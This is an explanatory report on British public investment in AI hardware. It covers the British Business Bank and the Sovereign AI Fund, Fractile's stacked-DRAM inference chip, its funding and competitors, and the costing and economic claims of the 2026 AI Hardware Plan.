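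The British Business Bank began moving towards buying shares directly after a 2017 Treasury review of long-term finance, which led it to create a subsidiary called British Patient Capital. In 2020 the Bank made its first direct investment, in the data company Quantexa. By March 2025 it held shares in 31 companies, and by June 2026 in more than 50, at a total cost of over £600 million. It now aims to invest more than £400 million a year this way, about a fifth of what it expects to put into British venture capital. The Bank says its first purchase in a company will typically be £10 million to £40 million, and that it may invest up to £75 million in one company over time.

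These amounts are mostly plans. In the financial year 2025/26 the Bank spent £188 million on 36 direct investments, an average of about £5 million each. Half were further purchases of shares in companies it already partly owned, which protect its stake from dilution. Spending then rose quickly. The total grew by at least £310 million between October 2025 and June 2026. At most £188 million of that was invested before April, so the Bank must have invested at least £120 million in about three months.

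### Why one funding round might use both

The Fund is supposed to find AI companies that matter to the country, usually when they are small and their products are unproven. The Bank's job is to fill gaps in business finance, and its direct investments go mostly to companies that have already grown and need larger sums. Each of the Fund's companies is likely to fail, but the loss is small if one does. The Bank risks more on each company and spreads its money over many industries and over loans as well as shares.

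The two investors also measure success differently. The Bank publishes a rate of return every year. Narayan told Parliament that the government will judge the Fund's value for money by how well it grows and anchors AI companies, attracts private investment and strengthens the industry, alongside the usual controls on public spending. A Fund spokesperson told EMEA Finance that the Fund will make a return for the Treasury, but gave no target. In principle, the Fund can therefore accept a lower return on a company it considers strategically important.

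James Wise, the Fund's chair, expected the two to invest in sequence. Companies that needed larger investments than the Fund makes would have a "hotline to the British Business Bank", Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reported. But in April 2026 both joined Ineffable Intelligence's first funding round, which raised $1.1 billion. The British Business Bank invested $20 million through British Patient Capital, less than 2% of the round, and the Fund invested an undisclosed amount.

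That round set the pattern for the Fractile purchase seven months later. In a very large round, the Bank can invest the larger sum, while the Fund can offer help with visas, computing time and government contracts. Buying together also lets the state take a larger holding than either investor's usual limits would allow, but it concentrates the risk because taxpayers bear the losses of both.

### The argument over state venture capital

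Supporters of state investment point to a shortage of British money for growing companies. Young (2026), in *British Business Bank puts UK scale-ups in 'fifth gear'*, reports that British pension funds hold about £3 trillion and put very little of it into such companies. Founders who need large sums turn to American or Asian investors, and some move abroad. Travers Smith links Labour's policy to the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments already take on much of the early financial risk in new technology and should own shares, so that gains from a few big successes can cover the public's losses on the failures.

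The shortage is a better argument for the Bank than for the Fund. Gregory Mostyn, who runs the legal AI company Wexler, said in UKTN's *UK's Sovereign AI fund is needed to avoid Trump era mayhem* (2026) that early-stage money was already plentiful and that British companies had to go to the United States for the largest rounds. Travers Smith agrees that British capital is scarce at the growth stage and doubts that the Fund will fix this. By comparison, a planned €5 billion European fund is meant to invest €100 million or more at a time. Wise answered that a small investment could still change a company's course, which is plausible for a firm of ten people that needs a supercomputer and a first customer.

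Even at the growth stage, companies that can't raise enough money in Britain may be able to raise it abroad. Sequoia, Nvidia and Google all joined Ineffable's round, and the company would very likely have found the Bank's $20 million elsewhere. In a round that popular, public money mostly changes who owns the last few per cent. This is known as displacement, where the state takes a place that a private investor would have filled and the company ends up with about as much cash as it would have had anyway. Ministers may still want the shares, for the profit or for a voice in the company, but they can't count the whole funding round as their achievement.

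The British Business Bank's evidence doesn't establish how often this happens. The Bank says it "crowded in" £4.3 billion of private capital alongside £1.3 billion of public money in 2025/26. This shows private investors were willing to join it, but some would have invested anyway. The Bank also reports that it supported deals worth 16% of all equity investment in smaller businesses between 2023 and 2025, but that percentage covers the full value of those deals, including other investors' money.

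The Bank's estimates of economic benefit have a similar weakness. The 39,000 additional jobs and £8.8 billion of extra output that it expects from its 2025/26 finance are forecasts over the life of that finance, and they cover loans to ordinary small firms as well as technology investments. FF News described the roughly £43 billion of extra output in the Bank's ten-year impact report as a projection too. A convincing test would compare companies that the Bank backed with similar companies that it turned down, counting how many in each group later grew and how many stayed in Britain.

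There is better evidence that the Bank has not wasted its money. It made a pre-tax profit of £426 million in 2025/26, three times the previous year's, and it reports a lifetime multiple of 2.2, meaning that each pound invested has produced £2.20 in cash returned and holdings still owned. Only £115 million of the year's gains were realised, so much of the profit probably depends on estimates of what its holdings are worth. The results also come largely from funds that private managers ran. The Bank made about half of its direct investments, by value, in the nine months to June 2026, so nobody will be able to tell for years how good it is at choosing companies itself.

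A new investor in a rising market is in particular danger of overpaying. Both public investors try to limit this risk by buying alongside private firms on the same terms. Leandros Kalisperas, the Bank's investment chief, said in ICAEW's *A busier business bank* that the Bank is subject to the same market discipline as its partners, who have to return money to their own backers. Buying on the same terms protects taxpayers from paying more than other investors, but not from overpaying when everyone does, as Graphcore's investors did in 2020.

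At the launch, Wise also boasted of the Fund's speed, and described meeting a company's founders on a Monday, examining the business on Tuesday and deciding on Wednesday. Good start-ups close funding rounds quickly, and a slow state fund would be left with the companies nobody else wanted. But one day is very little time to check a technical claim that private investors may not have checked carefully either.

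The remaining worry is that politics will influence which companies get money. The independent committee is a safeguard, and the managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, is a civil servant whom officials appointed without ministers' involvement. Ashman is the daughter-in-law of the former prime minister Tony Blair, which led to a parliamentary question about whether political connections had played a part in her appointment. In Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), the Fund replied that she was the strongest of more than 60 candidates and stays out of decisions that touch on her personal or financial interests. Wise's role needs similar care, because Wise is a partner at Balderton, a private venture firm that may want to invest in the same companies.

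Political pressure can also affect investments even when ministers don't choose the companies. Ministers announce the investments, so a committee that wants its budget renewed has good reason to prefer famous founders and large funding rounds that will make the news. Publishing the price of each investment would help outsiders judge whether this is happening, but the government will not comment on individual sums.

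## 2022 to May 2026: Fractile and its attempt to remove the memory bottleneck

Walter Goodwin founded Fractile in 2022, while he was a PhD student at Oxford's Robotics Institute and around the time Graphcore lost Microsoft as a customer. He bet that slowness in producing answers would one day limit AI models more than any lack of ability, and that slow memory was the cause. Tech.eu's *UK AI chip startup Fractile raises $220M* (2026) includes a post where Goodwin argues that this has now happened. Models working on hard problems already produce up to 100 million tokens, the words and word pieces that make up their text. At about 40 tokens a second, which Goodwin says is typical of existing chips, that takes a month. A chip ten times as fast would take three days.

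The argument applies best to work that must happen in sequence. When the parts of a problem don't depend on one another, an AI company can split them among many copies of a model, which shortens the wait without a faster chip.

### Why memory sets the speed of an answer

To produce a token, a chip reads the weights of the model's first layer from memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text. It then does the same with each later layer, using the previous layer's results, until the last layer produces the token. The fast memory on the processor holds only a small part of the model, so by then the chip has overwritten the first layer's weights and has to read every layer again for the next token. It can't start on the next token early, because that calculation depends on the token it has just produced.

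The maximum speed for one user is the chip's memory bandwidth divided by the data it reads per token. Suppose a chip has to read 100 gigabytes (GB) of weights for each token and can read 8 terabytes (TB) a second, about the bandwidth of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Reading them takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the chip cannot exceed 80 tokens a second, however fast it does arithmetic. With ten times the bandwidth, the reading takes 1.25 milliseconds and the limit rises to 800 tokens a second.

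The arithmetic takes far less time. If each weight occupies one byte, the chip reads 100 billion weights and does one multiplication and one addition with each. A chip that performs 4 quadrillion operations a second, also roughly the Blackwell level, finishes those 200 billion operations in 0.05 milliseconds. Its arithmetic circuits are busy 0.4% of the time. According to Stanciuc, Goodwin told the *Financial Times* that today's models are "drinking through a straw".

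When the chip reads a user's question, by contrast, it has all the text at the start, so it can fetch each layer's weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, the Google researchers Ma and Patterson (2026) call this phase prefill and the writing of the answer decode. They explain that arithmetic often limits prefill, while memory limits decode. More memory bandwidth therefore helps a lot when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, but little when a user submits a long report and wants a one-line verdict.

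Operators can already beat the 80-token limit by dividing a model among several chips. If eight chips each read an eighth of the weights, the limit rises to 640 tokens a second. But the chips have to exchange results at every layer, and Ma and Patterson point out that the delay on these many small messages matters more than the amount of data in them. Operators can also have a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check all the guesses in one pass. Today's hardware can reach high speeds, but giving one user eight chips is expensive. Fractile has to make these speeds cheaper, which is harder to prove than making one answer faster.

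### Sharing the weights among many users

Batching is the usual way to reduce memory reads. The chip reads a layer's weights once, applies them to the latest token in each of many conversations, and moves on to the next layer. For example, 32 users can share one read instead of each needing their own.

They can't share everything, because each user has a separate store of data called the KV cache. It holds sets of numbers, called keys and values, that the model produces for each token in a conversation and refers back to later. Storing them saves the chip from recalculating the whole conversation, but it has to read the cache every time it adds a token. According to *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026), a paper on stacked memory, each new token requires the full set of weights plus a cache that grows with the length of the text.

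Suppose the cache takes up 100 kilobytes per token, a realistic figure for a large model. A conversation of 1,000 tokens then needs 0.1 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 10 GB. On the chip in the example, memory bandwidth sets these limits:

| Users | Length of each conversation | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
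| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 100.1 GB | 80 | 80 |
| 32 | 1,000 tokens | 103.2 GB | 78 | 2,480 |
| 1 | 100,000 tokens | 110 GB | 73 | 73 |
| 32 | 100,000 tokens | 420 GB | 19 | 610 |

Serving 32 users at once multiplies total output by 31 and barely slows each user when conversations are short. When they are long, output rises only about eightfold and each user's speed falls by three-quarters. The 420 GB would also exceed the memory of a single Blackwell chip.

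SemiAnalysis, a chip-research newsletter, describes the resulting trade-off between total output, which largely determines the cost of a token, and the speed each user gets, which determines whether the service feels quick. Goodwin's 40 tokens a second is therefore partly a commercial choice, because an operator could put fewer users on each chip, serve them faster and charge them more.

Batching also affects how useful a high-bandwidth chip is. With ten times the bandwidth and the same arithmetic speed, the example chip could give each of the 32 users with long conversations 190 tokens a second instead of 19. With 320 users in short conversations, reading takes 16.5 milliseconds per step and the arithmetic takes 16, so the chip is already using its circuits well. Ten times the bandwidth would raise each user's speed only from 61 tokens a second to about 63. Fractile's approach therefore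 offers little to a busy, cheap chatbot but much more to AI agents that work for hours through long documents or large programs, a kind of use that is growing.

Many recent models complicate the calculation because they use only some of their weights for each token. Ma and Patterson give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 groups of weights called experts. Using only some experts reduces the data read for a single user, but the memory still has to hold them all. Users in a batch also tend to need different experts, so they share fewer reads. A good inference chip needs memory that is both large and fast, which engineers have found hard to provide.

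### Three places to put the memory

Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks of up to 16 layers of DRAM. A standard memory module has 64 data lines, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, while a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 and carries 40 times as much data, about 2 TB a second. Ma and Patterson list eight stacks on Nvidia's Rubin chip and a maximum of 64 GB per stack. At the standard's rated speed, the eight stacks would provide about 16 TB a second.

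HBM sits beside the processor and connects through the processor's edges. HotHardware identifies this as the main limit, because an edge has room for only so many connections. A bigger processor helps only partly, because doubling its width and height quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of its edges. Moving the data sideways also takes power, 2.5 to 5 picojoules per bit according to ServeTheHome's coverage of a talk by the American chip company d-Matrix. At 4 picojoules, moving 8 TB a second takes about 256 watts, not including the power used for calculation.

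HBM is also getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the price of an older type of ordinary DRAM fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. They say HBM's price rose because taller stacks of denser chips are difficult to make. Still, HBM is a standard product that factories already make in large numbers, so a chip designer who uses it takes less risk.

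The second option is to keep the model in SRAM on the processor, as Graphcore tried to do. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the bandwidth of a chip from Groq at roughly 80 TB a second, ten times the figure in the example. But the chip holds only hundreds of megabytes. An operator would need 200 chips of 500 MB each to store 100 GB of weights, and more to hold any conversations. Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole wafer of silicon. The processor has tens of gigabytes of SRAM, which is still too little for the largest models. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras both later had to add external DRAM.

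Fractile chose the third option, putting DRAM directly on the processor. *DeepStack* (2026), a paper on designing such chips, describes how it works. Manufacturers run vertical wires through the silicon and join the memory to the processor face to face. The most advanced method, hybrid bonding, connects copper pads on the two chips without solder. Data can then pass through the whole surface instead of just the edges, and it travels a much shorter distance. In *Going Vertical*, d-Matrix claims 20 TB a second for one stack, ten times an HBM4 stack, at 0.3 to 0.4 picojoules per bit. At that rate, moving 8 TB a second takes about 22 watts instead of 256. These are a seller's figures, but they show what engineers expect from the approach.

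| | HBM beside the processor | SRAM on the processor | DRAM stacked on the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | About 2 TB/s per HBM4 stack | About 80 TB/s on Groq's chip | 20 TB/s per stack, d-Matrix's claim |
| Capacity | Up to 64 GB per stack | Hundreds of megabytes on an ordinary-sized chip | More than SRAM, less than HBM |
| Energy to move one bit | 2.5–5 picojoules | About 0.05 picojoules | 0.3–0.4 picojoules |
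| Heat | Easier to cool, but moving data takes much power | No memory chips to overheat | Processor heats the DRAM directly |
| Manufacture | Standard but costly | No separate memory to attach, but many chips per model | Custom memory and difficult bonding |

Heat is the most awkward problem with stacking. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks faster as the memory warms, and in a stack the memory touches the hottest part of the machine. According to ServeTheHome, d-Matrix says liquid cooling can keep one layer of DRAM under 100°C if the stack gives off no more than half a watt per square millimetre. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly, since decode needs little arithmetic.

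A slow processor is a reasonable choice for a chip that only generates answers, but it would be weak at processing long prompts and serving very large batches. Ma and Patterson note that operators already often run prefill and decode on separate servers. Fractile might therefore sell its chips for use alongside Nvidia's GPUs, which would process the prompts. This would be easier than persuading customers to replace Nvidia's chips altogether, but the sales would be smaller.

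Fractile's claim about memory capacity is harder to judge. According to Evertiq, the company says its design has enough memory to run the world's largest models with long contexts. *DeepStack* notes that models with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights do not fit on a single chip, even with stacked DRAM. Fractile must therefore mean a system of many connected chips, whose speed will depend on the network between them as well as on the memory.

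Manufacturing adds another risk. HBM is a standard part, but custom DRAM fits only one processor, so a delay at the memory manufacturer would hold up the whole product. Bonding is also risky, because a serious fault in the memory, the processor or the joint can ruin both parts. Stacking lets Fractile avoid the competition for HBM, but not the wider memory shortage. Ma and Patterson report that the prices of all kinds of memory rose sharply in 2026.

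### From computing in memory to stacking it

Fractile first described a very different chip in its July 2024 launch announcement, published by Semiconductor Digest. The chip would do calculations in the memory itself, so that weights would never have to travel to a processor. Fractile also promised to use the same unmodified manufacturing processes as other leading AI chips. Goodwin told *Fortune* that computing in memory went a step further than Groq, which had moved memory onto the processor but kept the two separate (Kahn, 2024, *Startup with ‘radical’ concept for AI chips emerges from stealth*).

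Part of this work was analogue. An ordinary chip represents numbers as ones and zeros. In a typical analogue design, a grid of memory cells holds the weights, and circuits feed in the other numbers as voltages. Each cell passes a current that depends on its weight and voltage, and the currents add up in a shared wire, so the grid does many multiplications and additions at once. The method saves energy, but small variations in temperature or manufacture introduce errors. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research, backed Fractile's analogue work. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* said it was an open question whether the method could be precise enough for training large models.

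In May 2026, The Next Web's *Fractile raises $220m to take its in-memory-compute inference chip into production* (2026) still described a chip that would do its multiplications inside SRAM cells and remove most of the need for DRAM. Six months later, Fractile said it had developed "DRAM and logic stacked in 3D", making the memory it had wanted to avoid the basis of its product.

It is unclear when Fractile changed direction. Custom memory takes a long time to develop, so the work probably began well before November, and the press may have kept repeating an old description. The two designs could also overlap, because a processor with DRAM on top still needs some SRAM and might do some calculations inside it. Sacra's *Fractile*, written after the May funding round, says the company's processors "physically interleave memory and compute", which could describe either design.

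The change was probably sensible. Computing inside SRAM saves energy, but it doesn't make SRAM any smaller, so Fractile would have run short of capacity, as Graphcore did. Ma and Patterson also prefer keeping memory and processor on separate, nearby chips to putting processors inside DRAM, which forces programmers to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes. With separate chips, the pieces can be about a thousand times larger, which makes the software much easier to write.

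Fractile gave up one attraction of its original plan, since it can no longer rely only on unmodified manufacturing processes. Its experience shows how hard it is to plan a chip for AI. John Cassidy of Kindred Capital, an early investor, told *Fortune* that the team could judge what AI models would need five to ten years ahead, but within about two years Fractile had changed the kind of memory at the centre of its chip. Because it changed course before it had a product, its mistake was much cheaper to fix than that of Graphcore, which discovered its memory problem when its chips were already on sale.

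### How far the company's claims hold up

Goodwin says that chip performance has risen about a millionfold over the past 25 years and memory bandwidth only about 40 times, which implies that performance grew 25,000 times as much as bandwidth. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024) found that the peak arithmetic speed of AI hardware rose 60,000 times in 20 years and DRAM bandwidth 100 times. At the same rates, arithmetic speed would rise about 940,000 times in 25 years and bandwidth about 320 times, a gap of roughly 3,000. Goodwin's performance figure is close to this estimate, but the bandwidth figure is about eight times too low.

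Other measurements show a smaller gap, with arithmetic speed outgrowing memory bandwidth by less than a factor of five. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* finds that the more recent B200 has about seven times the arithmetic speed and four times the bandwidth of the 2020 A100.

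Goodwin's figure of 40 may refer to ordinary memory modules, which carried about 1 GB a second in 2000 and carry about 51 GB today. Data-centre GPUs use HBM because those modules are too slow. The millionfold figure probably also includes gains from using shorter, less precise numbers. A chip can do more operations a second with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but it also has less to read, because each weight takes up a quarter of the space. Counting the first gain without the second makes the memory problem look worse than it is. Memory has fallen behind computing, as Goodwin says, but by less than he claims. Fractile's case doesn't depend on his figures, because the 80-token limit follows from the bandwidth of today's chips.

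Fractile's speed claims have fallen over time. At launch, it aimed to run models 100 times faster than existing hardware at a tenth of the cost. In February 2026, Computer Weekly's *Fractile expansion demonstrates UK growth opportunity* gave the figure as up to 50 times. By May, The Next Web had seen the 100-fold claim, but also a 25-fold claim in more recent investor materials. In November, Goodwin claimed up to 10 times.

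The lowest figure is the most believable. It matches the tenfold advantage that d-Matrix claims for one of its stacks over HBM4, and it came after Fractile had settled on a design it could describe. A lower claim can be a good sign in a young chip company, because real circuits usually perform worse than simulated ones. But investors valued Fractile at seven times as much in November as in May, while the performance it promised fell.

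"Ten times faster" also means little unless it is clear what is being measured and which chip is the baseline. It could refer to the speed each user gets or to the total output of a machine that costs the same. A stack of memory with ten times the bandwidth of a Blackwell chip would have about five times that of a Rubin, and Nvidia may have a newer chip by the time Fractile's first product arrives in 2027.

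Nobody outside the company can yet check Fractile's claims on a finished chip. In July 2024, Fractile had tested its designs only in simulation. By May 2026 it had also reported results from small pieces of silicon, according to The Next Web, but no comparison with a working cluster of GPUs. A small test chip can show that a circuit works and how much energy it uses, but not whether a full-size stack will stay cool, how many stacks will be made without faults, or how fast a hundred of them will run together. Once Fractile has a complete system, it could submit results to InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open benchmark, which measures both the speed each user gets and total output. Nvidia has promised to submit results for its latest system.

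Customers will also judge the software. Goodwin told *Fortune* that much of CUDA exists to adapt GPUs to work they were not designed for, so Fractile's software could be simpler. That is plausible for a chip built for a single purpose. But Graphcore's engineers also built their own software, and it became one of the main complaints about the IPU.

### The competition in late 2026

Several companies had products on sale or in production while Fractile was still developing its first:

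- Nvidia has added a chip based on Groq's technology to its range. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia said a rack of these chips, the Groq 3 LPX, was already in production.
- Cerebras sells complete systems built around its wafer-sized processor. According to Sacra's *Fractile's Race to Production*, Cerebras, Groq and another American firm, Tenstorrent, already combine their hardware with software and ways for customers to use it over the internet.
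- d-Matrix has the design closest to Fractile's. It says its test chip, Pavehawk, met its targets for speed and power. Knight (2026), in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*, reported in November on its second-generation chip, which has DRAM beneath the processor.
- Etched is building chips for the type of model behind today's chatbots, and SambaNova has raised money to compete in inference, according to The Next Web.
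- OLIX is a British rival. In UK Government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, ministers named it as the fifth company in which Sovereign AI had bought shares.

Nvidia's use of Groq's technology weakens a central part of Fractile's pitch. In 2024 Goodwin could say that Nvidia sold general-purpose GPUs and had nothing built specially for inference. Nvidia can now offer GPUs for long prompts and a separate product for fast answers, and take responsibility for making them work together. Fractile may still have an advantage in capacity, since DRAM takes up much less space than SRAM.

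d-Matrix is a more direct threat. If its chip works as promised, it will confirm that Fractile chose a good design, but customers may already have bought d-Matrix's version when Fractile's reaches them. Memory manufacturers are moving the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026) describes a plan that ends with DRAM on top of the processor, and PieceMakers, a Taiwanese designer, expects to ship stacked DRAM in 2027, according to Downing (2026), in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*. If stacked memory becomes a standard part, Fractile will find it easier to obtain, but so will every other chip designer, including Nvidia. Fractile would then need an advantage in its processor, its software or its price. For a government that wants Britain to have something other countries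 need, a short lead in a popular design is worth much less than a lasting one.

### Money and people before the state bought shares

Fractile worked out of public view for two years before announcing a $15 million seed round, its first large one, in July 2024. Kindred Capital, Oxford Science Enterprises and the NATO Innovation Fund led the round. The British government is one of the NATO fund's backers, so the state already had a very small indirect interest in Fractile. Individual investors included Stan Boland, formerly of Icera, where Graphcore's founders had worked together. By then, Fractile had 14 employees and had raised $17.5 million in total.

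Direct public money followed in October, when ARIA awarded Fractile £5 million. Tech.eu's *Fractile receives £5M from ARIA Scaling Compute programme* (2024) reported that the company's project was one of 12 in a programme that aimed to cut the cost of AI hardware a thousandfold. This was a good use of a research grant because the idea was unproven, the sum was small, and a failure would still have taught engineers something. The grant was also more than a third of what Fractile had raised from private investors, so it probably made a real difference to how much the company could try.

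By then one of the founders, Yuhang Song, had left. Song, another Oxford PhD student, was chief technology officer until May 2024. The company's announcements name only Goodwin as founder and give the year as 2022. According to Song's account in The Star's *Oxford AI star Song Yuhang returns to China* (2026), the two founded Fractile in 2021 and Song was the leading founder at the time.

Accounts also differ on why Song left. *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations* (Pratty, 2026) cited three people familiar with the matter, who said Song left after concerns about links to China. Two of them mentioned Song's earlier studies at a Chinese university with military ties. The university, Beihang in Beijing, is on a US export-control list but not under British sanctions. A Fractile spokesperson said that Song left "to pursue other technical and business interests" and that people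 involved in early research often move on. Song wrote of leaving to pursue a "next venture" and has not commented on the press reports. Song joined Nanjing University in 2026.

The press account has less support than the number of articles suggests, because The Star relied on City AM, which relied on Pratty's publication, Sifted. City AM's *China ties force co-founder exit at UK AI startup Fractile* states that there is no suggestion of wrongdoing by Song or of any transfer of intellectual property. Suki Fuller, who advises start-ups, told City AM that American funding is "effectively off the table" for a company with a founder or senior executive from one of these universities. If that is right, Fractile had a strong commercial reason to want Song's exit, whatever Song's own reasons were, because it would soon depend on American investors.

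In February 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, announced Fractile's £100 million British expansion. The company was then known to have raised only about $40 million (£29 million) in private funding, including $22.5 million since the seed round. Fractile did not respond when Pratty asked where the £100 million would come from. It had 70 staff and was recruiting 40 more, and Computer Weekly reported that it aimed to have its chips ready that year. By May, the first commercial chip was due in 2027.

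Three months later, Fractile raised enough money to afford the pledge. Its Series B round brought in $220 million (£165 million) and was led by Accel, Factorial Funds and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, according to City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*. Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, also invested. The round valued Fractile at roughly $1 billion, so the new investors received about 22% of the company if the valuation included the new money and about 18% if it did not.

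Narayan said the round showed that British companies could attract global investment while keeping skilled jobs at home. The Next Web reported that Fractile had hired engineers from Graphcore, which gives some support to the claim about jobs, since at least some of the expertise that SoftBank acquired with Graphcore in 2024 had moved to another British firm. The global investment also suggests that Fractile did not need the state's money at that point. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Lead Investors on Fractile’s US$220 Million Funding Round* (2026) names neither the Sovereign AI Fund, which ministers had launched a month earlier, nor the British Business Bank among the investors.

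According to The Next Web, the $220 million was enough to finish the design, send it to the manufacturer, build the software and start work with the first customers. It was not meant to pay for mass production, so Fractile would have to raise more money before it could sell many chips.

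## June to August 2026: the AI Hardware Plan and the government's reasons

A month after Fractile's $220 million round, the government published the AI Hardware Plan for companies like it. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the plan at London Tech Week on 8 June 2026, and the government valued it at over £1.1 billion. The plan has four "pillars": innovation, skills, procurement and investment. In principle, a company could get a grant for its first prototype, test it in a publicly funded laboratory, sell an early machine to the state and then raise money to grow.

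### Where the £1.1 billion goes

Five items account for the total:

| Item | Amount | What it pays for | New or conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | £750m | A machine for the AI Research Resource, due in 2030 | Includes £100m that ministers had already announced |
| Playground Global fund | Up to £150m | Shares in hardware companies based in Britain | New, but conditional at launch |
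| Innovation | £120m | Grants, prototypes and testing | New programme |
| Skills | £80m | Bursaries, doctoral training and work with schools | £45m new |
| Hardware security | £18m | Research on processors that resist cyberattacks | New programme |

These add up to £1.118 billion, two-thirds of it for one supercomputer. The government set aside £400 million of the supercomputer's budget for specialised chips, including £150 million for an advance market commitment. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, which accompanied the launch, described £45 million of the skills money as new, which implies that £35 million was not. Subtracting that £35 million and the £100 million of earlier chip money leaves about £980 million of new commitments.

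Up to £150 million of this depended on a deal for which the British Business Bank still had to finish its checks and legal negotiations. Playground Global, a Silicon Valley venture firm, was to lead a fund for British hardware companies and open its first office outside the United States. The Bank described the deal as its largest investment in any fund. Pat Gelsinger, a partner at Playground, had invested in Fractile a month earlier. If the fund considers buying shares in Fractile or one of its competitors, the Bank will need to know how Playground handles Gelsinger's interest in Fractile.

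Ministers describe the £1.1 billion as "public and private investment", but the public money in the five items seems to add up to the full amount. Any private money in the Playground fund would be on top of that. The total also excludes the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which also appears under the investment pillar, and a second £750 million supercomputer, in Edinburgh, for work such as climate modelling.

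At least £20 million of the innovation money will expand the Scaling Inference Lab, which ARIA set up to test new AI hardware on realistic work. Such tests could help a company like Fractile, because customers have little reason to trust a start-up's own speed figures.

The skills funding looks small relative to the expected shortage of workers. The government expects the chip industry, which employed only 16,350 people in 2024/25, to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030. Undergraduate bursaries will rise from 300 a year to 500, for a total of 1,200 over three years. Even if each went to a different student who then joined the industry, they would fill only about a ninth of the gap. Until there are more engineers, British chip companies will spend some of their public money outbidding one another for the same people.

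### The economic return

Ministers expect AI chips to become one of the world's largest markets and think Britain is good enough at chip design to win part of it. In an April speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said the market was growing by 30% a year and would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* treated the 5% as a target, but Kendall only described what would follow "if" Britain secured it.

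The multiplication is right, but the source that the UK Government later gave for the $1 trillion does not support the claim. When the government repeated the claim in August, it linked to McKinsey's *The semiconductor decade*, which forecast that the whole semiconductor industry, including chips for cars and phones, would reach $1 trillion by 2030. McKinsey's *What's driving the semiconductor market* divides $1,065 billion among six segments, none of which is AI. In the plan itself, the government correctly applies the figure to the whole industry.

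McKinsey's forecast, which starts from 2021 sales, was also badly out of date. Six days before Kendall launched the plan, *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), from the industry's statistics body, WSTS, forecast total chip sales of $1.51 trillion for 2026 alone. By December, WSTS expected sales of $2.6 trillion in 2027, including more than $1.5 trillion of memory, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026).

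Newer forecasts make a $1 trillion market for AI chips plausible. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects AI data centres to account for more than 53% of chip revenue by 2030. Even if total chip revenue stayed at the $1.94 trillion Gartner forecasts for 2027, that share would be worth about $1.03 trillion. However, much of it would go to memory manufacturers.

The best-known forecast for AI processors, the chips that Nvidia and Fractile design, comes from AMD, which sells them. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, predicted that the market would grow from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion by 2030, according to GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*. Su's previous figure was $500 billion. AMD also published a $1 trillion figure in November 2025, but that included general-purpose processors and networking, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to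 double-digit share*. At Kendall's more cautious growth rate of 30%, sales would rise from the same $200 billion in 2025 and pass $1 trillion in 2032.

The 5% share, which would be worth about £37 billion, is much harder to believe than the size of the market. A study that the government commissioned and published with the plan estimated that the whole British chip industry earned £10.6 billion in 2024/25, and projected about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth is high. Britain would have to earn more than twice that high estimate from AI chips alone. One very successful company could break the trend, as Nvidia did when its revenue rose almost fivefold in two years, but that would be an extraordinary result for Fractile or any other start-up.

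Most of the $50 billion would probably leave the country anyway, because foreign factories would make the chips. The table compares two cases in which one British company earns the full $50 billion, one with a gross margin of 75%, like Nvidia's, and one with a margin of 50%, because the company has to charge less. In both cases the company spends $10 billion on research, sales and administration, 70% of it in Britain. It pays Britain's full 25% corporation tax on its profits, and British investors own a fifth of its shares.

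| Billions of dollars | 50% margin | 75% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50 | 50 |
| Manufacturing, memory and other direct costs, all abroad | 25 | 12.5 |
| Research, sales and administration | 10 | 10 |
| Profit before tax | 15 | 27.5 |
| **What stays in Britain** | | |
| Research, sales and administration | 7 | 7 |
| Corporation tax | 3.75 | 6.88 |
| British investors' share of the remaining profit | 2.25 | 4.13 |
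| Total | 13 | 18 |

On these assumptions, Britain keeps between 26% and 36% of the revenue. It would keep more if the company assembled its systems in Britain, as Fractile plans to do in Bristol. It would collect less tax if the company used the Patent Box, a scheme that taxes profits from patents at 10%. Even $13 billion a year would be an excellent return on a £1.1 billion plan, but the country would gain less than that because many of the engineers would otherwise have well-paid jobs elsewhere in Britain.

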